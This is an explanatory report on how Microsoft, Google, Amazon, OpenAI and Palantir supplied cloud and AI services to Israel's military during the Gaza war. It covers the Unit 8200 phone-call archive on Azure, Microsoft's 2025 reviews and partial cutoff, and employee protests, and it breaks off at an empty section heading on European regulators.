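# Technology companies and Israel's war in Gaza: the dispute over accountability for AI and cloud services

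## What did the companies agree to supply to Israel's military?

Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), used American commercial technology in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rented it storage and computing power. It also bought AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through Microsoft. The data-analysis firm Palantir signed a partnership with the Israel Ministry of Defense. Journalists, employees, lawyers and UN experts now dispute whether these suppliers share responsibility for what the military did. Francesca Albanese, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council, alleged in 2025 that the companies are complicit in international crimes. The dispute depends largely on what each company sold, much of which is still secret.

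The war followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. Israel set out to eradicate Hamas, and also fought its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in the Irish Examiner, reports that more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon by February 2025, according to the two territories' health ministries. DCD's *Microsoft deepened relationship with Israel's military during Israel-Gaza war* cites a January 2025 Al Jazeera estimate of more than 46,700 Palestinian deaths. Neither count includes deaths from the fighting between the failed ceasefire of January 2025 and the later one of October 2025.

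### The military's own targeting software

The IDF builds its target-selection systems itself. Gospel, which it launched in early 2021, sorts through Israel's digitised intelligence and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender narrows lists of potential targets, including people. An intelligence officer who had used it told the AP that it ranks each person from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be a militant. The ranking draws on intercepted phone calls and family ties, such as whether someone's father is a known militant who served time. Unit 8200, a branch of Israeli military intelligence, intercepts and analyses communications, which is why it keeps coming up in the dispute.

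The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the military's Lavender programme at first marked about 37,000 people, and Daily Sabah's *Microsoft's Israel ties during Gaza massacres exposed in leaked files* repeats that figure. According to a January 2025 Drop Site News article, *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, the military later scaled the programme down. The Dutch group Palestina Komitee reposted the article.

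Even when a target gets a high score, people still have to approve the strike. The IDF says its analysts work with high-ranking officers to examine each target independently and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians. But Tal Mimran, a reserve legal officer for the military for ten years, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. With AI systems, the military now approves hundreds a week. Mimran worries about confirmation bias, because some reviewers may be lazy and others may be afraid to go against the machine and turn out wrong.

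Soldiers who worked with the systems said a suggestion can be wrong before anyone reviews it. Sometimes the data attached to a person is false. One officer recalled a list of high school students whom the system had misidentified as potential militants. The software can also draw a bad inference from accurate data, as when it flags a house whose owner has links to Hamas but lives elsewhere. The IDF says the tools produce more targets faster without a loss of accuracy and have often helped it reduce civilian casualties.

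### Cloud, models and military software

The AP describes Israel's targeting systems as in-house, and nothing above shows that an American company built Gospel or Lavender. The American companies sold other things, three of which are worth distinguishing.

The simplest service is general cloud storage and computing, which a hospital or a bank can also rent. The customer rents space and processing power in someone else's data centre and decides what to put there.

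Vendors also sell ready-made AI models to any customer. These models can transcribe speech, translate it or answer questions about a long document. The customer decides what to use them for, such as subtitling a lecture or transcribing an intercepted call.

Software sold for military work, such as a system for analysing enemy targets, differs from both because the vendor knows its purpose from the start and designs for it.

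Most of the legal and ethical argument is about how much a seller knew and how close its product came to a strike, and these differences bear on both. But the categories overlap. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that material the military transcribes and translates on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can then be cross-checked with the military's in-house targeting systems. Technical support also blurs the categories, because an engineer who helps an intelligence unit set up its cloud may learn more about the unit's work than a company that only rents out servers would.

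Microsoft's account relies on the same distinctions. In May 2025 the company acknowledged providing Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud storage and AI services that included translation, according to an AP report in Fortune. Middle East Monitor's *Microsoft confirms it provides cloud & artificial services to Israeli Defence Ministry* (2025) reports that the company denied supplying surveillance or combat software. Even if Microsoft's description of its products is entirely accurate, it does not establish how the ministry used them.

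### Microsoft's contracts

Microsoft has sold to the Israeli state for decades, and much of the trade is routine. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) lists IT systems, enterprise software, cybersecurity and development tools among its work for the IDF and the ministry. In 2018 the government was paying more than 100 million shekels ($27 million) under a framework agreement for Office, Windows and server software, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Renews Licensing Agreement With Microsoft* (2018). The government had announced that it would not renew the agreement because new licence terms would have doubled the price, but it signed a new deal three months later. Who Profits, a research group that campaigns on corporate involvement in the occupation, also lists the Israel Police and the Israel Prison Service as customers.

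The best-documented military contract is Microsoft's 2021 agreement with Israel's Ministry of Defense, which ran for three years and was worth $133 million, according to a document the AP reviewed. It made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The military has at least 635 subscriptions, which Microsoft lists under divisions, units, bases or project code words. Microsoft classes the military as an "S500" client, which gives it top priority, and at least nine employees in Israel work on its account, including a senior executive who served 14 years in Unit 8200.

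The war brought the companies more business, partly because it strained the IDF's own servers. *Leaked Documents Expose Deep Ties between Israeli Army and Microsoft* (Abraham, 2025), published in +972 Magazine, draws on leaked records from the ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that describe Microsoft staff embedded with military units. The Guardian's report, *Microsoft deepened ties with Israeli military to provide tech support*, valued the technical-support deals at $10 million or more. Microsoft engineers helped Unit 8200 and Unit 9900, which collects and analyses visual intelligence, use cloud infrastructure. Another $30 million of support projects was under consideration in 2024, according to Daily Sabah, which drew on documents that Drop Site News had obtained.

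Another contract came to light only in September 2026, when Shehadi (2026) reported for Middle East Eye, in *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza war*, that Microsoft had signed it in 2024 and did not confirm which services the defence ministry received. According to *Soykırımın teknoloji ayağı*, a summary of Middle East Eye's reporting by Haksöz Haber, a Turkish site openly hostile to Israel, the contract was a software licence worth about $125.4 million. The Israeli finance ministry had already published the entry in March 2025, in a long list of the defence ministry's purchase commitments in its report on the 2024 budget.

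The $133 million and the $125.4 million may cover the same line of business at different times. A three-year contract from 2021 would have run out around 2024, so the software licence may have replaced it, though that is a guess from the dates. "Software licence" could mean Office and Windows for every desk in the ministry, or software used more directly in the fighting. Microsoft has since disabled a set of services to one unit within the ministry, as company president Brad Smith announced in September 2025 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

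### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Microsoft lost Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract, to Google and Amazon Web Services, as DCD notes. Under the $1.2 billion contract, the two companies provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state, including the military. That sum covers the whole state and doesn't show the military's share, so it can't be compared directly with Microsoft's defence contracts.

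There is some evidence that Google wanted that share to grow. In the weeks after 7 October, it stepped up efforts to give the defence ministry more access to its AI technology because it was concerned that the military would turn to Amazon instead, according to Drop Site News. The military has not hidden that it uses all three big clouds. In 2024, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the IDF's computing centre, gave a presentation on the "very significant operational effectiveness" that AI had brought in Gaza, with the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services on the screen behind her. The logos are weak evidence about any particular system, and Drop Site News wrote that nobody outside knows which companies' services Lavender ran on.

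The terms of Nimbus may matter more than its price. According to press reports in October 2025, the contract limits Google's and Amazon's power to suspend service. If those reports are right, the two companies gave up in 2021 much of the ability to suspend service that Microsoft used in 2025.

Other American firms have had a less prominent role. The military has used server farms or data centres from Cisco and Dell, and cloud technology from Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary.

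### Palantir

Palantir proudly sells to armies and intelligence agencies. In January 2024 its board met in Tel Aviv for the first time, in solidarity with Israel, according to Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Palantir, Israel Agree Strategic Partnership for Battle Tech* (2024). That week its co-founders Peter Thiel and Alex Karp met Israeli defence officials, and the company announced a "strategic partnership" with Israel's defence ministry to support "war-related missions".

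The public knows little beyond that phrase. Neither side disclosed which products the ministry would get, what it would pay or which units would use them. *What is Palantir doing in Israel?*, an article published later that month in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that Palantir expected revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. It also stated that Bloomberg had reported a coming sale of AIP, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which can analyse enemy targets and propose battle plans. But Bloomberg's story on the agreement mentions AIP only as a product Palantir had introduced the year before, and notes that the company did not disclose the technology involved. It is reasonable to guess that the agreement included AIP, but Bloomberg's story does not confirm it.

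Karp has often explained the company's position in public. At Tel Aviv University that month, Karp argued that businesses keep quiet because they think they can get by without an opinion on Israel, when in fact everyone has one. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, Karp named Booz Allen, Anduril and Palantir as the only companies that had been publicly pro-Israel over 7 October. CTech's *Palantir supplying Israel with technology to help in war effort* (2024) records both appearances. Karp has also acknowledged that some employees left Palantir because of its stance. In a letter to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which puts allegations to companies and publishes their replies, Palantir (2025) described the work as part of its support for US allies and liberal democracies, and noted that it began before the attack.

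Palantir wrote the letter in response to articles in The Cradle and The Nation. It understood the articles to describe it as a developer of Gospel and to link it to Lavender. Palantir wrote, "We have no relationship to these programs and their use", and added that both systems predate its announced partnership with the ministry.

The dates support the denial less strongly than they appear to. Gospel does go back to 2021, but Palantir says some of its presence in Israel also predates the war, and Globes called the January 2024 deal an "upgraded" agreement, so there was an earlier one. Better support comes from Globes, which also reported that Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had examined Palantir's system and decided against it. Palantir was understood to be helping with logistics and manpower instead.

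Globes gave believable reasons for Israeli reluctance. Palantir supplies its own analysts along with the software, so a customer has to discuss classified material with a foreign company's employees and comes to depend on them. An unnamed figure in the Israeli defence market also complained that local firms could build the same thing.

The public evidence does not support the claim that Palantir built or ran Lavender or Gospel. One of the articles, in the passage that Palantir quotes, conceded that +972's investigation of Lavender does not name the company. It argued only that the systems seem to be of the same category, which is weak evidence that Palantir built them. Globes did not name its sources on this point either, and it was writing about two weeks after the partnership began, so its report does not cover the rest of the war. Palantir's denial names only Lavender and Gospel, and in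 the same letter the company says it is proud to support Israeli defence "in other programs and contexts", which it does not describe. The letter therefore leaves open whether Palantir's software has helped to choose targets in Gaza in some other way.

### The companies' rules on military use

OpenAI was one of two suppliers that loosened their published rules during this period. Its terms barred military use until January 2024, when new terms allowed "national security use cases that align with our mission" but still banned using its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. OpenAI told the AP that it has no partnership with Israel's military. The IDF used OpenAI's models without one, by buying them from Microsoft through Azure. According to the AP's reading of internal company data, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had reached nearly 200 times its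 pre-attack level by March 2024. The order of events does not prove that the new terms caused the rise, but by then a vaguer test had replaced the outright ban. The wording of that test, as the AP reports it, does not settle whether translating an intercepted call counts as harming someone if the translation helps to pick a target.

Google followed in February 2025, when it removed from its public ethics policy a pledge not to use its AI for weapons and surveillance. Employees and critics had been able to quote that pledge back at the company. Google now wrote instead of AI "that protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". The change cannot have let Google into the Israeli market, because Nimbus was by then nearly four years old and Google's reported push for more defence ministry work was more than a year old.

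## What did journalists find about how the services were used?

The contracts do not show how the military used the services. The fullest public account is an Associated Press investigation from February 2025. Its reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of the interviewees spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed internal Microsoft data and documents. Microsoft declined to comment, and the military would not answer detailed questions about American commercial products.

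The company data is good evidence of how much the military used the services. The investigation relies mostly on the soldiers' accounts for what the military used them for, and often on a single soldier's account for a particular claim.

### How much the military used

The Associated Press found that the data the Israeli military stored on Microsoft's servers doubled between just before the war and July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The military's use of Microsoft's computing power grew by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. Some of the military's subscriptions, of which there were at least 635, had names that identify the user, such as "8200".

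Later coverage repeats the AP's finding that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI tools rose nearly 200-fold from before the attack to March 2024. This figure is the hardest to interpret, because the AP did not publish the starting amount. An increase from one hour of transcribed audio a week to 200 would produce the same figure as an increase from 1,000 hours to 200,000. The figure shows that a tool the military had used comparatively little became much more important to it within six months. It doesn't show how many strikes the tools contributed to, if any, because translating a supply manual counts as use just as translating a phone call does.

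A month earlier, Abraham had reported a smaller rise, sevenfold in October 2023 and 64-fold by March 2024, based on leaked commercial records. According to DCD, that calculation starts from September 2023, when the military had been buying OpenAI's GPT-4 model for only about a month. The two multiples may cover different tools and start from different dates, so they don't necessarily conflict. But the gap between them is a good reason not to treat either as precise.

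Abraham reported that translation made up about half of the military's average monthly consumption of AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included tools for turning speech into text and for analysing documents. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. Abraham plausibly takes this as a sign of combat or intelligence work, but the documents do not show how units used the tools. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that military intelligence bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

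A unit's role can give a misleading impression of which services it used. One buyer was Ofek, the air force unit that manages the military's database of potential targets, but DCD describes what it used as Microsoft's communications and messaging systems.

Microsoft's support records show that about two weeks after the attack, someone at Unit 8200's base asked the company to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". Microsoft's support staff therefore had notice that the unit was running something on Azure that it considered critical to the war. The company's global Azure support team responded to about 130 direct requests from the military in the first ten months of the war, according to the Associated Press.

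### From an intercepted call to a strike

An intelligence officer who works with the systems told the Associated Press that the military uses Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages that it collects through mass surveillance.

The AP's sources described faults in translation but none in the interception itself. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the software confused two meanings of an Arabic word that can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it before people who had been talking about payments could end up on a target list. The AP does not identify the product that made the mistake.

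OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, sometimes adds text that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. The Microsoft data shows that the military made heavy use of transcription tools and OpenAI models but doesn't list which ones, so it is unknown whether the military used Whisper.

Officers then search the text. The officer who described the process uses Azure to find a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document, or people giving each other directions. An intercepted call in someone's profile is listed with its time and the names and numbers of the people on it. Listening to the audio or reading the translated transcript takes an extra step, so an officer in a hurry could give weight to a call without knowing what anyone said.

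The military then cross-checks this material with its own target-selection systems, for example to pinpoint a location. Bad data in a profile can do harm at this stage even if every translation is right. The students whom the system took for potential militants were listed in an exam spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, that was attached to several people's profiles. It named at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza. An officer who noticed this said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those files.

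Human review is the last step before a strike. The military's rules require an Arabic-speaking officer to check any translated call or other intelligence used to identify a target, and the military says the process involves several layers of people. Both of the errors above partly support that account, because a person caught each one. But in the "payment" case, the assigned reviewer missed the error, and someone who wasn't assigned to check it caught it. The same officer worried that colleagues, some of them under 20 and under pressure to find targets quickly, would jump to conclusions.

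Even if the military is right that the extra speed has not reduced accuracy, approving ten times as many strikes at the same error rate would mean hitting ten times as many wrong targets. Neither the military's statement nor the soldiers' anecdotes include an error rate, so they do not show whether accuracy rose or fell. OpenAI's statement that it has no partnership with Israel's military is consistent with everything the AP reported, since the sales went through Microsoft.

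### The strike on the Hijazi family's car

In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike hit the car in which Hoda Hijazi was driving her mother and three daughters away from the fighting on the Lebanese border. Hijazi survived, but the strike killed her mother and the girls, Rimas, 14, Taline, 12, and Liane, 10. A shop's security camera filmed the mother and one of the girls loading water into the car shortly before the strike, and the family argues that Israeli drones should have seen them. The day after the strike, the Israeli military released video of it with a statement about hitting "just over 450 Hamas targets". The Associated Press matched the road in that video to the place where the girls died.

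An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. He thought AI had probably picked out a residence in this case, and that other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left, and people in the target room would have decided to strike it. He said the error could have happened at any stage, because old information could have flagged the wrong house or the crew could have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source with knowledge of the strike confirmed that it was a mistake.

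This is the best-documented individual strike in the investigation, but the evidence doesn't connect it to a specific product. The officer inferred AI's role from general practice. If a mistranslated call produced a wrong address, the fault would lie partly with the software and partly with whoever checked the translation, but better software would have made no difference if the address came from an informant. The military denied using AI during the airstrike but refused to say whether AI had helped to select the target. It told the AP that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome".

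### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation with much more specific evidence about Microsoft. It drew on internal Microsoft files and interviews with 11 people at the company and in Israeli military intelligence. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, Unit 8200 had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The title comes from a slogan used inside the unit, which described an ambition rather than a measured rate.

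The unit typically kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to. Before it had the archive, it had to choose in advance whom to record, and its own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With the archive, an officer who became interested in someone could listen to what that person had said weeks earlier, which required the unit to record nearly everybody.

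By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Guardian equates this with about 200 million hours of audio, but that figure is based on storage size, not a count of recordings, and some of the data may belong to other units. +972 Magazine reported that Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 about keeping such material in Europe, because French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting the service.

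Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from early 2021 to late 2024, championed the project. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. According to internal records seen by The Guardian, Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and moving gradually towards 70% of the unit's data, and called building the partnership "so critical". Microsoft disputes that Nadella personally supported the project. It says that he attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting and that there was no discussion of what the data would contain.

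The records do not show whether Nadella knew about the calls. Sariel seems to have spoken of "sensitive workloads" without mentioning phone calls. There is stronger evidence that lower-level employees knew. Documents suggest that Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files, and some staff in Israel, including Unit 8200 veterans, appear to have known the purpose. One intelligence source said that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when the unit runs out of server space for audio.

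Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped prepare deadly airstrikes. One said that before a strike on someone in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. The Guardian does not report why. The officers may have wanted to confirm that the target was there, or to estimate how many civilians were close by, which could have led them to call off a strike. Other sources said officers used the archive to research and identify targets.

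In the West Bank, sources said, it was used to find excuses to arrest people when there was no good reason, and some in the unit claimed that it had been used for blackmail or to justify a killing afterwards. Several also insisted that it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, though it did not prevent the attack of 7 October.

Microsoft replied that it had no information about the kind of data Unit 8200 stored and had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity. A senior Microsoft source said the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. The military at first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was working, or had ever worked, with it to store or process data.

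That last denial is very hard to believe, because Microsoft had acknowledged in May that it supplied Azure storage to the defence ministry. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) reports that in September the company found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The claim about airstrikes has weaker support, because it comes from anonymous sources inside the unit and the parts that Microsoft confirmed concern storage and AI services.

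### Reporting in 2026

The most specific new allegation is that in July 2024 someone with an IDF email address asked Google's cloud division to help make its Gemini model better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) bases its account on documents that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the whistleblower identifies as a military contractor. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the customer later reported that the problem had resolved itself.

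Google responded that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for "any meaningful usage". At Google's list price of 15 cents a minute for tracking objects in video, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage, enough for a trial but far too little for an air force's daily work. The documents mention a commercial model and a military task, but no strike. The whistleblower connects the request to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

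The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that only AI could produce targets that quickly, at about 430 a day, and make mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions. But the commercial tools are a poor explanation for the pace, since those five weeks ended four months before the 64-fold and 200-fold levels of March 2024. Ben Daniel also recounts that two days into the war, when the chief of staff said the army lacked 5,000 approved targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. Given that attitude, the government might have bombed heavily even without the software.

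Journalists have documented the use of commercial services in intelligence work, including work that sources say contributed to airstrikes, but no published record links a named commercial model to a particular unlawful strike. Such a record may not always exist. A US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Israel's military refused to say whether AI had helped to select the Hijazi family's car, so it is unclear whether the military could have found out.

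## Why did Microsoft cut off some services, and what did that change?

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli military unit, because its terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It made no finding about airstrikes. Four months earlier it had examined its work for Israel's defense ministry and found nothing wrong.

### From "no evidence" to the cutoff

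Microsoft began the first review after press reports about the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI drew objections from employees and the public. Its lawyers directed the work, and an outside law firm helped gather facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms.

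Microsoft admitted that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supply. Both limits are real, but neither explains why the review missed the call archive, which had been on Azure since 2022, according to The Guardian. A reader of the May statement could easily have assumed that Microsoft had at least checked its own data centres.

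The Guardian's story appeared on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to look into what it called "additional and precise allegations". The company said its standard terms prohibited the use The Guardian described, and it promised to publish the factual findings.

On 25 September, 50 days after the story, Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) identified it as Unit 8200 and reported that Microsoft had, the previous week, told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms of service.

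Smith described steps "to ensure compliance with our terms of service" but never wrote outright that the ministry had broken them. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed. It has not disclosed the ministry's reply.

### An inquiry that never opened the files

Covington's investigators worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft presents this as a matter of principle, because it promises all its customers that it won't read their data in this kind of investigation. That promise would also matter to other customers, such as a hospital that keeps patient records on Azure.

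Similarly, the owner of a self-storage warehouse knows how much space a customer rents, what the customer pays and perhaps what the customer said when signing the lease. If the customer asked for shelves for thousands of audio tapes, the owner can guess what is inside, but can't tell who is on the tapes or what the customer does after playing them.

Covington could learn from billing records that the ministry used a lot of storage in the Netherlands, and from emails what engineers thought it was for, but it could not learn from these records whose calls the unit had kept. Microsoft has publicly described evidence only about which services the ministry used. It seems to have relied partly on The Guardian for information about the contents of the archive. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its outside sources "had information we could not access".

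This method was very unlikely to show whether the archive contributed to airstrikes, because the military holds the records of its strikes and the investigators did not look at them. The cutoff therefore neither confirms nor refutes what the Unit 8200 sources said about airstrikes.

Surveillance was also a more convenient reason than harm for Microsoft to cut off services, because it let the company drop one project and keep the customer. In May 2025, Microsoft said its terms banned any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, that would make it difficult to sell to any army at war. When Microsoft closed the inquiry a year later, it said the terms prohibited "certain uses", and gave mass surveillance of civilians as its example. The new description doesn't prove that the terms changed.

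### What Microsoft still supplies

Most of the relationship survived, as far as outsiders can tell. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists the same services to the ministry as the company listed in May 2025, before the cutoff, including translation. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks, and Smith told employees in September that the decision did not affect that work.

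The Israeli military reportedly uses Microsoft's translation service on intercepted calls before checking them against its targeting systems. Microsoft may have disabled translation for Unit 8200 and left it running for other units. Outsiders cannot check, because Microsoft has not published which subscriptions it disabled, or how many.

The Microsoft summary also describes emergency support that the company gave the Israeli government in the weeks after 7 October, outside its normal commercial terms, to help rescue hostages. Microsoft approved some requests and refused others. This shows that the company can judge a sensitive request by its purpose when the customer has to ask, but that is harder when a customer just rents more storage.

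### Did the cutoff limit the surveillance?

There is little sign that the cutoff deprived the Israeli military unit of its archive of phone calls. JTA, a Jewish news agency, relayed The Guardian's report that the call data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, left the Netherlands within days of the August story. The larger figure of 11,500 terabytes covered Israeli military data in general. If the report is right, publication led the unit to move the archive more than a month before Microsoft disabled the storage, and the cutoff mainly stopped the unit from storing data there again.

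Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions, so the claim remains unconfirmed. In its own summary, Microsoft cites public reports that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competing cloud. If the data did move to Amazon under Project Nimbus, the contract reportedly gives Amazon less power to suspend service than Microsoft had.

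Unnamed Israeli military officials played down the loss, telling Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the IDF's operational capabilities were undamaged (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). Officials would probably have said this whether or not it was true, but it fits the report that the data had already been moved, and no published evidence contradicts it.

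Berger, a researcher at Stanford Law School, nevertheless considers the episode important. Berger argues that intelligence agencies need outside restraint and that the usual sources of it are weak. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and Unit 8200 had a reason to collect more data after it was harshly criticized for failing to prevent the 7 October attack. A company that owns the infrastructure can refuse service, as Microsoft did. Some Israeli reporters called this the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel.

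Berger is right that Microsoft showed it could enforce its terms against a military customer. That is a change from May, when it was still defending the relationship without reservation. But withdrawing a service ends a surveillance programme only if the customer cannot run it elsewhere. Unit 8200 had at least its own servers and, reportedly, a competing cloud. Such a programme would be much harder to continue if all three big providers refused to support it.

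The power to cut off services also has drawbacks, which Berger takes seriously. If foreign companies can cut off an intelligence agency, agencies will avoid them, and then no supplier will be able to object. It is also unclear which services a company should cut off. Microsoft objected to the use of its storage and AI services for mass surveillance, but an analyst could write up the same intercepted calls in Word. Berger suggests that companies publish clear policies in advance, and that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

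### What moved Microsoft

Press reporting is the best-supported explanation for Microsoft's decision. Microsoft opened its second review because of The Guardian's story, and Smith credited the newspaper by name. The first review, which followed more general reports and complaints from employees, had ended with no action against the ministry.

Employees mattered too, although their influence is hard to separate from the press's. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft workers, had demanded since 2024 that the company end its contracts with Israel's military. In August 2025 protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. The company had already announced the Covington inquiry, so the encampment can't have caused it, but the protest kept up the pressure while the lawyers worked. Employees who talked to The Guardian may have had more influence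 than those who protested publicly.

Microsoft dismissed four employees who had taken part in the protests, saying they had breached its policies. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, calls the dismissals apparently retaliatory and warns that they may discourage employees from reporting human rights problems internally. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza".

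That warning matters more at Microsoft than it would at most companies. If investigators won't look at customers' data, the company depends on employees to notice and report problems.

In a similar dispute earlier, Google dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, and it kept the contract. So protests and dismissals alone don't necessarily lead to a cutoff. Microsoft also faced a detailed leak about one project that its published terms clearly prohibited, and it was apparently free to suspend that project without losing the rest of the business. One comparison can't show which of these differences was decisive.

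There is weaker evidence that investors and rights groups prompted the September decision. Microsoft acknowledges that shareholders raised concerns during 2025, but the shareholder vote came ten weeks after the cutoff, and the first legal warning letter and the first data-protection complaint also came afterwards. Their efforts matter mainly for whether Microsoft goes further, which the protesters also want. *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (KIRO 7, 2026) reports that, a year after the encampment, organisers said the company still had to end its work for the Israeli military.

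### How the inquiry ended

Microsoft published its closing summary in June 2026. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement, and its factual findings "remain the same". In the summary, Microsoft neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier statement that it had found no evidence of harm.

The rest of the Microsoft summary is mostly about procedure, and sets out five steps:

- a stronger human rights review before the company signs national security contracts;
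- a closer look at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security work as circumstances change, with more attention to conflict zones;
- better guidance for employees on what the policies allow and when to raise a question;
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

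The item on security clearances matters because an Israeli employee with a clearance may learn what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling managers in Redmond. Microsoft does not describe this as the problem, but it would help explain how some staff in Israel could have known about the phone calls while the company maintained that it did not. Better guidance won't solve this if Israeli law forbids disclosure, but Microsoft could still decline work that its senior managers aren't allowed to know about.

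None of the five steps involves looking at customers' data, so a unit that did not disclose its plans could build another archive without Microsoft noticing. The reforms would work better against a project like the first one. Engineers reportedly expected that project to involve raw intelligence and audio files, so an alert reviewer could have asked about it before the contract began.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice argues that the summary falls short of Microsoft's promise to share its factual findings. That seems fair, since the findings take up a few sentences and add almost nothing to what Smith wrote nine months earlier. The group also complains that the summary includes no remedy for the people affected and no internal accountability, and gives few details and no deadlines for Microsoft's reforms. The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026, a month before the company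 published the summary, which does not mention the departure.

Two of the group's points are overstated. It complains that Microsoft does not explain the review's method, but the company does explain the most important part, which is that investigators used only business data. The group also writes that the review found the military had stored mass surveillance data on Azure, but Microsoft has said only that it found evidence supporting "elements" of the news story that alleged this.

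### Complaints to European regulators

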